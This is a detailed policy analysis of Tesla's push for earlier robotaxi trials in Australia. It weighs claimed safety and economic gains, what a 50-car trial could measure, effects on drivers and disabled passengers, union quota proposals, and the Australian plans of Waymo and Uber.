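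Some of the same gains are available without a new law. A study by the insurer IAG, reported in *New IAG study* (Hines, 2026), found that 60 per cent of drivers turn off their existing driver-assistance systems. It estimated that leaving them on could prevent 7,850 casualties.

### What if the later years count too?

Tesla may have meant that starting two years earlier would speed up adoption for decades, which would make the claim much more reasonable. If adoption followed the same path but began two years sooner, Australia would have as many automated vehicles each year as it would otherwise have had two years later. By 2050, it would have gained roughly two extra years of benefits at the 2050 level, when there should be far more of these vehicles than in 2027.

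In the Centre for International Economics' central scenario, about 30 per cent of Australian vehicles can drive themselves by 2050, and each light vehicle among them can do so for about 75 per cent of the distance an average vehicle travels. Automated driving would then make up roughly 22 per cent of travel. If it reduced deaths by 80 per cent on that share of travel, a rough calculation suggests it would save about 470 lives over two years.

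The estimate of 470 lives is still too high, because ordinary cars will get safer too. The study assumes that driver assistance alone will cut crash costs by 34 per cent for cars, compared with 71 per cent for automated vehicles. Automation therefore adds about 37 percentage points, which reduces the estimate to around 220 lives. On this reading, "hundreds" is just about right, but it would take more than 20 years to save that many.

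The calculation also assumes that the law is what holds adoption back. BITRE, the federal government's transport research bureau, treats regulation as one of several factors in its forecasting model, along with price, consumers' willingness to pay and the supply of vehicles. If Tesla had permits in 2027 but lacked reliable software or enough suitable cars, an earlier law would bring adoption forward by less than two years.

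Tesla's comparison of 2027 with 2029 also leaves out the conditional deployment that ministers plan to allow from 2027. If that deployment can go ahead without the Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL), Tesla can't count the deployment's benefits as gains from changing the date.

### Is $10 billion realistic?

Reaching $10 billion in the first two years alone would be as hard as saving 200 lives. The Centre for International Economics puts the total cost of Australian road crashes at about $25.5 billion in 2020, including deaths, injuries and damaged property. Even if automated vehicles did 10 per cent of all driving and cut the crash costs of that driving by 80 per cent, they would save about $4 billion over two years, and the other $6 billion would have to come from other benefits.

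Most of the economic benefit would probably come from saving drivers' time. If the fleet of 5,000 robotaxis averaged 30 km/h and replaced drivers who cost $40 an hour, it would save almost $1 billion over two years, before the cost of the cars, charging and remote staff. Lower crash costs would add less than $60 million. Part of the benefit would be pay that human drivers lose.

The Centre for International Economics study, prepared with the engineering firm WSP, is the most detailed official estimate available. It covers Level 4 and 5 vehicles of all kinds, including trucks and buses, from 2020 to 2070. In the central case, automated vehicles save more than 8,000 lives and bring a net benefit of $1.4 trillion, almost all of it after 2050.

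| Billions of 2020 dollars | To 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer and less serious crashes | 0.0 | 15.4 | 136.4 |
| Savings in drivers' and travellers' time | 0.1 | 126.0 | 1,418.9 |
| Congestion for existing traffic | −0.1 | −55.0 | 375.6 |
| Congestion from extra traffic | 0.0 | −5.2 | −243.2 |
| Extra cost of the vehicles | −0.2 | −62.8 | −409.9 |
| Net result, including smaller items | −0.2 | 13.4 | 1,398.8 |

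The study estimates a small net loss to 2030. In Tesla's model, moving the law to 2027 brings a benefit of more than $10 billion, which is close to the study's net benefit for the whole period to 2050. The two figures may not be comparable, because Tesla's could exclude the cost of buying the vehicles. The study's benefits from 2031 to 2050 total about $150 billion before costs.

Counting the later years also helps Tesla's case here. The study estimates benefits of about $40 billion a year, excluding the cost of the vehicles, once automated vehicles exceed half the fleet. Two extra years of those benefits would be worth far more than $10 billion. But they are decades away, and economists usually give less weight to distant benefits. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, which is common in Australian policy analysis, a dollar in 2055 is worth about 14 cents today. The $10 billion figure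 is hard to assess without knowing how many years the association's model covers or what discount rate it uses.

The official study also has weak points, including its central safety assumption, which is the average of two American figures. The higher figure, 93 per cent, is the share of crashes in which human error was a leading factor, and using it assumes that automated vehicles would make no serious errors of their own. The lower figure, 48 per cent, comes from actuaries who excluded crashes where bad weather or a technical fault could have stopped the system from working, or where people might have misused it. The average seems more plausible now than it did in 2021, because Waymo has since reported a larger reduction over hundreds of millions of kilometres.

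Automation may also have become cheaper since the study, which assumes that it adds $20,000 to the price of a car. Tesla sells the whole Cybercab for about US$30,000 before the subscription. Cheaper cars would raise the net benefit and probably speed up adoption. However, the Department of Infrastructure's *Research on road transport technologies* warns that Australians may switch to electric cars faster than the study assumes, which would reduce the fuel and emissions savings from automation.

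The study's estimates range from a net loss of about $305 billion by 2070, with slow adoption, expensive vehicles and small benefits, to a gain of $3.4 trillion, with fast adoption, cheap vehicles and large benefits. A single figure such as "more than $10 billion" does not show this uncertainty.

The government's regulatory analysis, by the Office of Impact Analysis, compared ways to regulate, not starting dates, so its support for a federal law doesn't show how a two-year delay would affect safety or the economy.

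Other estimates are consistent with the formula. A researcher quoted by the Bankwest Curtin Economics Centre cited an estimate that fully automating Australian transport would save more than 1,000 lives and $16 billion in crash costs each year. At that rate, saving 200 lives in two years would require automating about a tenth of the country's transport. RoadSafe's *Britain in the fast lane for self-driving vehicles* (2025) puts Britain's potential saving at 3,900 lives, but over 15 years.

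### Congestion and empty cars

Robotaxis could make traffic worse before they make it better. Automated vehicles can eventually drive closer together and react faster than people, which lets a road carry more cars. But early ones may drive cautiously and leave larger gaps, and they share the road with human drivers. In one simulation cited by the Centre for International Economics, road capacity fell by 17 per cent on motorways and 21 per cent on arterial roads when cautious automated vehicles made up 20 to 40 per cent of the fleet. At 80 to 100 per cent, with more capable vehicles, capacity rose by 18 to 37 per cent, depending on the road.

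Another simulation, however, found small improvements in city traffic as soon as automated vehicles reached 10 per cent. The study's central case follows the more pessimistic research and includes $55 billion in extra congestion costs by 2050, which would not arise if the optimistic research is right. A trial of 50 cars would be too small to affect a city's traffic.

Cheaper and easier travel also encourages people to travel more. The study assumes that a 10 per cent fall in the total cost of a car trip, including the traveller's time, leads to 3 per cent more car travel. Some of this extra travel is beneficial, especially for older people and people with disabilities who can't drive. But the extra cars slow down everyone else. The study estimates that the resulting congestion will cost $248 billion by 2070, more than three times the $75 billion benefit to the people making the new trips.

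Some of the extra traffic would be empty cars. The study notes that owners might send their cars home instead of paying to park, though it does not estimate the cost of this separately. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. If a robotaxi is empty for a third of its distance, a 10-kilometre ride involves 15 kilometres of driving. That may be no worse than a taxi, which also drives to its next customer, but it is worse than a private car that makes the same trip and parks.

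According to The Driven's *Bumpy path predicted for self-driving cars in Australia* (2026), a two-part study by researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne similarly found that automated vehicles could reduce emissions and the need for parking, but that poor policy could cancel these gains by putting more cars on the road, drawing people away from public transport and encouraging urban sprawl. A government could limit these effects by charging for kilometres driven without passengers or for driving in busy areas. The quoted parts of Tesla's submission list environmental benefits but don't mention these risks.

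### What could a trial prove about safety?

A trial of realistic size could not prove that Tesla's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because deaths are too rare. If the cars drive N kilometres without killing anyone, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on their true death rate is about 3/N per kilometre.

The 3 comes from the chance of driving N kilometres without a death, which is about e^(−rN) if the true death rate is r per kilometre. This chance falls to 5 per cent when r × N is about 3, so a car with a death rate above 3/N would have less than a 5 per cent chance of recording no deaths over that distance.

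Human drivers in Australia are involved in about one death per 200 million kilometres, so showing that a robotaxi is at least as safe would require 600 million kilometres without a death. Fifty cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would cover 3.65 million kilometres a year, so they would need about 164 years to reach that distance. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need about eight years.

Injuries are more common, so counting them gives an answer sooner. The table uses injury counts from the government-commissioned study, converted from people injured to injury crashes, and the same 260 billion kilometres of driving a year.

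| Event | Approximate human rate | Distance needed with no such event | Time for 50 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | One per 200 million km | 600 million km | 164 years |
| Crash that puts someone in hospital | One per 8 million km | 24 million km | 6.6 years |
| Crash that injures anyone | One per 1.2 million km | 3.6 million km | About 1 year |

A year without any injury crash would therefore be useful evidence. But even if Tesla's robotaxis had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, they would still have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one in 3.6 million kilometres. One such crash would raise the required distance by about 60 per cent. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate covers all Australian roads and relies on estimates of minor injuries, many of which go unrecorded.

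A short record without incidents proves little, and Tesla's own figures are an example. In July 2026, its head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (about 612,000 kilometres) with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the same rule, the true rate could still be as high as one notable incident every 204,000 kilometres. The claim also depends on what Tesla considers notable.

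A trial can show that a system is dangerous more easily than it can show that one is safe. If the cars had an injury crash every 200,000 kilometres, a fleet of 50 would have about 18 in a year, and the state would know within months that something was wrong. For evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, Australia would have to rely mainly on data from much larger fleets overseas and use the trial to check whether those results apply in Australia.

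### What can a small trial measure?

The National Transport Commission says trials are for learning how automated vehicles interact with other road users and local conditions. Fifty cars are enough for this, because these interactions happen far more often than serious crashes.

Takeovers by safety drivers are probably the most useful events to record. If drivers had to step in once every 10,000 kilometres, a year's trial would record about 365 takeovers, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 per cent. The state could also see where they happened. If they clustered around school zones or tram stops, Tesla would know what to fix, or the state would know which areas to exclude. Simulations could then help show how serious each takeover was.

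Robotaxis that block roads become a concern once they run without a safety driver. A state could record how often a car stops where it shouldn't, how long it stays there, and whether remote staff can move it or someone has to drive out to it. Other drivers would notice these delays most, but they rarely appear in crash statistics.

In Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked a lane that emergency services needed after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, and a deputy constable had to clear it by hand, according to auto connected car news' *Autonomous self driving vehicle news* (2026). Fifty cars might meet few emergencies of that size in a year, so the state could stage some with its fire and ambulance services to test whether the cars give way to sirens, obey police directions and let crews move them quickly.

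A trial with passengers could also test who can use the service. Useful measures would include waiting times in outer suburbs, the share of bookings from people who use wheelchairs, and how many of those trips the company could not provide. Average satisfaction scores would miss the people most likely to have trouble, because the two-seat Cybercab has no driver to fold a wheelchair or guide a blind passenger to the door.

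The same trial could measure how far robotaxis drive empty, which would improve on the guesses in the economic studies. Tesla's cars already record where they go, so the company would only need to report how many kilometres they drove with and without passengers. A short survey could show how riders would otherwise have travelled. If most would have taken a bus or walked, the robotaxis would add traffic and replace very little human driving.

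## Who would gain and who would lose?

If robotaxis succeeded in Australia, Tesla and its passengers would probably gain the most, and taxi and rideshare drivers would lose the most. A driverless ride could cost Tesla about a third of a Sydney taxi fare, mainly because Tesla would have no driver to pay. A trial of 50 cars would hardly affect anyone's income, so the argument is about the larger fleet that might follow.

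### Tesla's profits

In the third quarter of 2026, Tesla's net profit fell 43 per cent from a year earlier to US$787 million, while its deliveries fell only about 2 per cent to 486,532 vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). Deliveries had risen 25 per cent in the second quarter, so over the two quarters Tesla delivered about 10 per cent more cars than in the same months of 2025.

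Tesla is partly funding its new businesses with profits from its old one. Its research and development costs rose 69 per cent in the third quarter to US$2.76 billion, Tencent News reported. Income from regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy to meet emissions rules, fell 73 per cent to US$113 million. The credits cost Tesla almost nothing to produce, so the lost income directly reduces its profits.

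Robotaxis have brought Tesla very little revenue so far. Tesla's second-quarter report does not list this revenue separately, but it includes a chart of paid robotaxi distance since the service began, and the chart's axis ends at 2.5 million miles (4 million kilometres). At an assumed fare of US$2 a mile, total robotaxi revenue would be less than US$5 million, compared with US$28 billion for the whole company in that quarter alone.

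In July, Tesla's finance chief said capital expenditure would grow for two or three years as the company expanded its robotaxi fleet, robot production and computing (CFO Dive, 2026). Tesla has since lowered its 2026 forecast from more than US$25 billion to more than US$20 billion (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*). The forecast also covers data centres and factories, so the cut doesn't show whether Tesla is buying fewer cars for its own fleet. With about US$45 billion in cash and short-term investments, Tesla could easily afford an Australian trial.

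### Elon Musk's pay plan

Musk also has a personal stake in robotaxis. In November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him shares worth about US$1 trillion. Information Age (2026) put this at A$1.5 trillion and reported that he can receive the full amount only if Tesla's robotaxis are widely adopted.

The plan has four product goals, along with targets for profit and for Tesla's market value, which would have to reach US$8.5 trillion for the full award.

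| Product goal | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles delivered | More than 10 million |
| 10 million active FSD subscriptions | 1.74 million |
| 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation | About 1,300 registered in Texas, not all carrying passengers |
| 1 million humanoid robots delivered | Tesla is still preparing for large-scale production |

Musk could earn part of the award without reaching the robotaxi goal, because each portion requires a higher market value and one more operating target, and many of those targets are for profit. But a driverless robotaxi in commercial service would count toward both the robotaxi goal and the vehicle goal, which also includes cars delivered to customers. A trial car with a safety driver wouldn't count toward the vehicle goal unless Tesla had sold it.

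### How much is Australia worth to Tesla?

Australia is a small market for Tesla. The roughly 140,000 Teslas in the country in September 2025 were less than 2 per cent of the 8.5 million the company had delivered worldwide by then. But Tesla named Australia among the countries where it set delivery records in the second quarter of 2026.

FSD subscriptions don't bring in much here either. If the owners of all the roughly 40,000 Australian cars that could run the system at launch paid the full $149 a month, Tesla would receive about $72 million a year. Those subscribers would equal only 0.4 per cent of the 10 million in Musk's plan.

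A large robotaxi business could earn considerably more. If Australians spend $10 billion a year on taxis and rideshare, an assumed figure, and Tesla wins a tenth of it, Tesla would earn $1 billion a year, or around 0.6 per cent of its current annual revenue. At $2 per paid kilometre, that would take about 10,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 kilometres a day and carrying passengers for two-thirds of that distance.

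A trial would earn far less. Fifty cars working at the same rate and charging $3 per paid kilometre would take about $7 million a year, and a depot, staff and permits could easily cost that much. Tesla is more likely to want the trial for its longer-term benefits. An Australian service would give Tesla experience with driving on the left, which would also be useful in Britain and Japan, and could help sell cars to people who hope their own Tesla will eventually drive unsupervised.

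### What would a robotaxi ride cost?

The table estimates the cost of running a Cybercab in Sydney. Only the price of the car comes from Tesla, converted at $1.50 to the US dollar. The other inputs are assumptions, including that the car drives 200 kilometres a day for five years.

| Cost | Assumption | Per km driven |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | US$29,990, or about $45,000, with no resale value | $0.12 |
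| Energy | 0.12 kWh per km at 35 cents per kWh | $0.04 |
| Cleaning, servicing and tyres | $30 a day | $0.15 |
| Insurance | $10,000 a year | $0.14 |
| Remote staff | One person per 20 cars, 12 hours a day, at $50 an hour | $0.15 |
| Total | | $0.60 |

Passengers pay only for the kilometres they ride, so those have to cover the empty ones as well:

cost per paid kilometre = cost per kilometre driven ÷ share of kilometres with a passenger

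If a passenger is on board for two-thirds of the distance, the cost per kilometre with a passenger is $0.60 ÷ 0.67, or about $0.90. A 10-kilometre taxi ride in Sydney might cost $30, or $3 a kilometre, and an Uber is often somewhat cheaper outside busy periods. On these assumptions, Tesla could charge much less than either and still have money for software development, depots, tax and profit.

The result is very sensitive to how much human help the cars need.

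| Change to the example | Cost per paid km |
|---|---|
| None | $0.90 |
| Half the distance is empty | $1.20 |
| One remote worker for every two cars | $2.93 |
| A safety driver in every car at $40 an hour, 12 hours a day | $4.50 |

A trial with safety drivers would therefore lose money at taxi fares. Remote staffing affects the cost per paid kilometre more than the price of the car does. Doubling the Cybercab's price would add about 18 cents per paid kilometre, while needing one remote worker for every two cars instead of every 20 would add about $2. Tesla doesn't seem to publish this ratio, so outsiders can't tell how close its American service is to one worker for every 20 cars.

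Passengers would get the savings only if Tesla had to compete with other robotaxi companies. With several in a city, fares should move towards the cost of providing the ride. If Tesla were the only one, it could charge slightly less than Uber and keep the difference.

### Who drives now, and what do they earn?

Most rideshare drivers in Australia work as independent contractors. They supply their own car, pay a commission to the app and have no paid leave. Many taxi drivers use an operator's taxi and either pay rent or share the takings. Since August 2024, the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, has been able to set minimum standards for "employee-like" workers on digital platforms, which can include rideshare drivers.

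The number of these drivers and their earnings are hard to estimate. Many drive part-time, and some use several apps, so adding up each company's drivers would count some people more than once. Fares overstate drivers' pay because drivers have to cover the cost of the car.

A taxi driver who works 12 hours and drives 200 kilometres, two-thirds of that distance with a paying passenger, would take about $400 at $3 a kilometre. If the car costs as much to run as the Cybercab in the table, about $90 of that would go on the vehicle, energy, upkeep and insurance. The driver would be left with roughly $26 an hour before any commission or network fees, and much less on a quiet shift.

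Each robotaxi could replace about 2.4 full-time drivers, since it doesn't take weekends or holidays. Fifty robotaxis could do the work of about 120 full-time drivers, and 5,000 the work of about 12,000. Fewer jobs would be lost if lower fares attracted people who would otherwise have driven themselves or stayed at home.

Robotaxis would also create some jobs. At one remote worker per 20 cars, 5,000 robotaxis would need about 600 full-time remote staff, plus cleaners and mechanics. But a former driver might not want or get one of these jobs, and the remote work could go overseas unless the law requires it to stay in Australia.

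Higher minimum pay would help drivers now, but it would also make robotaxis comparatively cheaper and give companies more reason to replace drivers.

### The union's 95 per cent proposal

The Transport Workers Union (TWU), which represents rideshare drivers and other transport workers, has asked the government to reserve 95 per cent of transport jobs for human drivers in the early rollout of automated vehicles. The share could fall over time, but not below 85 per cent. Information Age reported that the union made this proposal to a separate parliamentary inquiry, on artificial intelligence.

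The TWU describes robotaxis as an "urgent threat" to workers and wants a "human-focused deployment model" in place before they arrive. Besides the quota, it wants companies to consult workers and unions, keep humans in control and accountable, and put productivity gains into wages, conditions and new jobs for those they displace. The union also wants proof of social and economic benefits.

The TWU (2018) warned the New South Wales Labor conference that if governments didn't regulate artificial intelligence, job losses from it could widen the gap between high and low wages. The union compared the risk with food delivery, where it said companies had exploited workers because the law hadn't kept up with the technology. Rideshare is also a fair precedent for the union's concern, because it spread through Australian cities before states changed their taxi laws.

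### How would anyone measure the quota?

The quota's effect would depend heavily on whether the government counted working hours or vehicles. A city might have 30,000 taxi and rideshare drivers, each with a car, who together do the equivalent of 10,000 full-time jobs. A quota of 5 per cent of working hours would then allow about 200 robotaxis. A quota of 5 per cent of vehicles would allow 1,500, which could do more than a third of the work because each operates far longer than a part-time driver. At 15 per cent of vehicles, robotaxis could do all of the work.

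"Transport jobs" would be an even looser measure if it included trucks, buses and deliveries. A company could then replace a large share of taxi drivers while humans still held more than 95 per cent of transport jobs.

Counting rides would be simpler, since the apps already record them. In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists proposed that humans drive at least 85 per cent of a robotaxi operator's rides during a three-year pilot, according to *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Uber calls this mix of robotaxis and human drivers a "hybrid network".

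A quota for each company would suit Uber, because it already has human drivers, while Tesla and Waymo mostly don't. If 95 per cent of rides had to be human-driven, Tesla would have to provide 19 human-driven rides for every robotaxi ride. A fleet of fifty robotaxis doing a total of about 670 ten-kilometre rides a day would require nearly 13,000 human-driven rides, making an independent trial almost impossible. A quota across the whole city would avoid this, but the government would have to decide how to share the robotaxi allowance among companies.

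If the government adopts a quota, a citywide cap on robotaxis' share of rides or paid kilometres seems fairest. It could exempt small trials, which threaten few jobs and would provide the evidence needed to set a sensible cap.

### Would a quota be a good idea?

Sellers reports that Waymo opposes hybrid-network rules as unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services in several cities without them. That is true while robotaxis are few, but it doesn't address the union's concern about what happens when they become cheap and common. Tesla's description of the arrival of automated vehicles in Australia as "inevitable" doesn't address that concern either.

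Uber seems to support quotas mostly for commercial reasons. Robotaxis make up less than 0.5 per cent of its trips, but companies such as Waymo can run their own apps, which leaves Uber with no commission. A former Uber executive told the Financial Times that "for AVs to scale, drivers have to lose."

The standard economic objection is that a quota protects jobs by keeping rides expensive. Passengers would pay for this, including people on low incomes who don't own a car, and the benefit would go to all drivers, including those who would have found other work easily. If robotaxis turned out to be safer, a quota would also delay that benefit. Limiting automated vehicles to between 5 and 15 per cent of the work would also give up much of the time they could save in passenger transport.

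The best argument for a quota is that it slows the change down. Job losses are much easier to bear when spread over ten years, as people retire or move on, than over two. The evidence that companies will voluntarily share their savings with former drivers is weak, and a quota at least gives the union something to bargain with.

A levy could also raise money for drivers without limiting the number of robotaxis. In August 2026, Atlanta's rideshare drivers' union asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to US$1 on each robotaxi ride to fund training and grants for displaced drivers, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). If 5,000 Australian robotaxis gave 24 million rides a year, a $1 levy would raise $24 million, or about $2,000 for each of the 12,000 full-time jobs they could replace. That might pay for a short course but would not replace lost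 wages, so more substantial support would need a higher fee or money from the government budget.

### What has happened to drivers in cities with robotaxis?

The evidence that robotaxis have already cut drivers' pay is thin. The Atlanta union says its drivers have reported lower pay, longer waits between rides and fewer fares since Waymo started there in June 2025. These reports are plausible, and drivers would notice a change before it appeared in official statistics. But the reports come from a group campaigning for a fee, and the changes could have other causes, such as more people signing up to drive or the apps changing their rates.

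Unions in Washington, D.C., opposed a bill to allow robotaxis because they feared job losses. The OECD's *Labor Unions Oppose Washington, D.C. Robotaxi Legislation Over Job Loss Fears* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard because harm to wages and employment is plausible but has not yet happened there.

Uber's figure of less than 0.5 per cent suggests that robotaxis have had little effect on its drivers overall. But it leaves out rides booked through Waymo's own app, and a company-wide average could hide large losses in a few cities. A better test would compare the change in drivers' hourly earnings after robotaxis arrived with the change over the same period in similar cities without them. An Australian state could collect this data by requiring the apps to report drivers' pay and waiting times, starting a year before a trial begins.

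### Taxi licence holders

Taxi licence owners have less to lose from robotaxis because their licences have already lost most of their value. When states limited taxi numbers, owners could lease out or sell their licences, and one in Sydney could fetch around $400,000. Rideshare drivers then offered much the same service without a taxi licence, and licence prices collapsed. New South Wales removed its limit on taxi numbers in 2023 and paid owners $150,000 for each Sydney licence. In 2024, Uber agreed to pay $271.8 million to settle a class action by taxi and hire-car drivers, operators and licence owners.

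Robotaxis would do little to reduce the value of taxi licences where anyone can get one, because those licences have little scarcity value left. Licence owners would have more to lose in places that still limit numbers. Taxi operators are now the most exposed, since they own the vehicles and depend on fares. They would keep some protection if only taxis could pick up passengers from ranks or the street.

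The licence dispute also gives governments a precedent for compensation. New South Wales funds its payments to licence owners through a levy of a little over $1 that passengers pay on each taxi or rideshare trip. It could use the same method to help drivers if robotaxis displaced them. But owners received compensation because they had lost an asset, and contractors who lose work have no comparable asset to be compensated for.

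### Passengers with disabilities

Blind people could gain a great deal from robotaxis, because they can't drive and often depend on others for transport. The president of the National Federation of the Blind of New Jersey told a state Senate panel that driverless cars would be a "game changer" (Route Fifty, *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel*, 2026). Tesla made the same argument in *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, which asked supporters to fight restrictions on its cars in the state, citing older people who want to stay independent and people with disabilities who want more ways to travel.

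For people who rely on taxis, the main benefit would be cheaper fares. Someone who takes ten 10-kilometre taxi rides a week at $3 a kilometre spends $300. If the fare fell to $1.50 a kilometre, they would save $150 a week, which could let them afford to take a job or see friends. Blind passengers would also need an app that works with a screen reader.

The two-seat Cybercab is much less useful to people in wheelchairs. Someone who can move into a car seat may need a carer to load the chair, and the two of them would take up both seats. Someone who has to stay in their wheelchair could not use a standard Cybercab, because they would need a ramp or lift, enough headroom and a way to secure the chair. Tesla is developing a larger vehicle, the Robovan, but has not yet offered rides in it.

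Robotaxis could make travel harder for wheelchair users. Wheelchair-accessible taxis cost more to buy and run, and their drivers carry other passengers between wheelchair bookings. If those other passengers switched to Cybercabs, some operators might give up their accessible taxis, and wheelchair users would wait longer for those that remained.

A state could prevent this by requiring a robotaxi company to provide accessible vehicles with similar waiting times and fares. A company with only Cybercabs could pay an accessible taxi operator to provide those trips. For a small trial, that would be cheaper than designing a new vehicle and would let wheelchair users take part from the start.

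The National Transport Commission's *Submissions* page lists 2024 responses on the national law from the disability groups Blind Citizens Australia, Vision Australia, Queenslanders with Disability Network and Advocacy for Inclusion. Their members have different needs, so a trial that tested only whether blind people could use the service would not show whether people with other disabilities could.

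### Would Australians ride in one?

Most Australians are still wary of robotaxis. *Is Australia ready for a robotaxi revolution?*, an article by the market research company Fifth Quadrant, reports a survey in which 30 per cent of respondents said they would feel comfortable in a fully autonomous vehicle and 35 per cent were willing to use a robotaxi. Millennials and Gen Z were much more willing than Baby Boomers. The article gives no sample size or survey date, so the difference between the two percentages may not mean much. Fifth Quadrant also sells research to the transport industry, although these results do not favour robotaxis.

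People may answer more favourably once they have seen the cars or taken a ride, especially if it costs half as much as an Uber, and less favourably after a serious crash. Tesla wouldn't need most Australians to like the idea to fill its cars. Fifty robotaxis could handle fewer than 1,000 bookings a day, and in a city like Sydney, with more than five million people, curious people alone would probably make that many.

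Public opinion matters more among people who never ride in the robotaxis. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers would share the road with the cars without having chosen to, and they vote for the state governments that issue the permits. A minister could struggle to defend a trial if most voters distrusted the cars, professional drivers feared for their jobs and wheelchair users couldn't ride.

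## Who else wants to run robotaxis in Australia, and how did other countries start?

Waymo and Uber also want to run robotaxis in Australia. Neither appeared to have permission for a trial by early December 2026, although Waymo had been talking to the federal government for well over a year. Britain's approach is the closest to what Tesla is asking for, because Britain decided to allow driverless pilots before its full law takes effect. The pilots were meant to let companies start earlier, but there is no sign that they have made the full law take effect any sooner.

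### Waymo's talks with the government

Waymo approached the federal government privately, while Tesla made its request in a published submission. The best evidence of Waymo's talks is a set of emails that the Department of Infrastructure released under freedom of information law, after blacking out many names and passages.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Waymo's head of international policy emailed officials to renew contact about importing automated vehicles |
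| 31 July | Waymo and the department discussed its plans |
| Early August | The department described ways to import the cars |
| 16 September | The department sent more detailed guidance |
| 22 October | Waymo introduced officials to GRACosway, a lobbying firm it had hired |
| 28 October | The transport minister's office turned down a meeting with the minister |
| 5 November | Waymo was due to brief federal and state officials |
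| 18 November | An adviser to the minister offered to meet Waymo instead |

The department pointed Waymo to the import approval for test vehicles, which it called the route "most commonly used for trials". It also described a type approval for cars that substantially, but not fully, meet the Australian Design Rules (ADRs). These cars can depart from the rules in more than minor ways if they are still suitable for public roads. Waymo's Jaguars have ordinary controls, so they should have a better chance of qualifying than a Cybercab.

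Information Age reported that Waymo wrote to the transport minister, Catherine King, in October to request a "confidential briefing" on its "2026 plans in Australia". Her deputy chief of staff later offered a meeting. The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter that obtained the documents, reported that Waymo briefed the minister's office.

A second release by the Department of Infrastructure contains the invitation to the November briefing. The guests listed include an acting head of road safety and a general counsel, but the department blacked out the name of the state involved.

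GRACosway also sent the officials a study of Waymo's economic impact in California. It projected that a stronger automated vehicle industry would add nearly 90,000 jobs and about US$102 billion a year to the San Francisco Bay Area's economy by 2035. The projection assumes that about 5 per cent of the region's jobs shift to work related to the industry. It is a poor guide for Sydney because Waymo and several of its competitors develop their technology in the Bay Area, while an Australian service would mostly need people to clean, charge and repair the cars.

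### Did Waymo start a trial in 2026?

Waymo never publicly committed to a date. A spokesperson told The Sizzle in early 2026 that the company did "not have specific plans or a timeline to share" for Australia. This doesn't necessarily contradict the letter to King, since Waymo could have had plans it wasn't ready to announce.

Waymo's talks with New South Wales were at an early stage in October 2025. Transport for NSW said it was arranging a first meeting with the company before the end of the year, Libatique reports in *Waymo in talks to test driverless taxis on Sydney roads*. Startup Daily reported that Waymo had not applied for a trial at that point. Waymo later began looking for an office in Sydney, according to an Australian Financial Review report cited by Information Age.

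No Australian application or approval for Waymo had become public by early December 2026. New South Wales would have had to publish an approval, so a trial there in 2026 looks very unlikely. Waymo still seems interested. In October 2026, Information Age reported that Waymo's parent company was pushing for Australian trials. *‘Like Victorian drivers’* (Mulcrone, 2026), an item for the Perth radio station 6PR, called Australia a "key expansion market" for Waymo but gave no source.

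Waymo has been more specific about its plans for other countries. Waymo (2026) announced in October that it and Toyota would start testing an automated version of the electric Toyota bZ4X in Japan in 2027. They plan to take the car to Britain and other markets later. The partnership could eventually make an Australian launch easier, because Toyota already sells a right-hand-drive bZ4X there.

Waymo planned to start in Germany by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). If it does the same in Australia, people will probably see its cars on the road long before they can ride in one.

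### California's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their use there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another seemed to try to get past police who were slowing traffic, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June after similar incidents in construction zones.

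*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that the order changed Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Waymo can therefore still carry passengers on city streets and presumably test on freeways with a safety driver. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 American operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The ban covers only California, although a motoring journalist told 6PR that the cars had "just been banned" from US freeways. Waymo chose to stop elsewhere while it evaluated the cars' performance. It also pointed out that the incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries, according to Paoletto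 (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

Waymo's favourable crash statistics could not have revealed this problem, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and doesn't count cars that drive into roadworks without hitting anything. An Australian trial would probably expose such incidents sooner, because the company would have to report any breach of the law within 24 hours.

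The Californian order also shows that a regulator can limit where robotaxis drive without stopping the whole service. Tesla asked Australia for this kind of staged response in 2024. But the problem came back after earlier restrictions and fixes, so a regulator would need to test a company's repairs before lifting the limits.

### Uber's plans

Uber is looking at launching automated vehicles in Australia by 2027, according to *Driving change*, Dudley-Nicholson's report for the news agency AAP. Uber relies on other companies for the driving technology. In Abu Dhabi, Dudley-Nicholson rode at 80 km/h in a driverless van from one of these partners, WeRide. The van braked and honked when a human driver strayed out of a lane. It was one of 1,200 automated vehicles that Uber and its partners planned to introduce in the Middle East.

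Uber already has passengers, drivers and an app in Australia, which Tesla would have to build up for a robotaxi service. Uber could also send a human driver when a trip goes outside the area where its robotaxis work. But it would need a partner willing to bring cars to Australia and prove they are safe. Under the planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL), that partner would probably be responsible for the driving.

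No other company seems to have announced a date for robotaxis in Australia.

### How Britain allowed pilots before the full law

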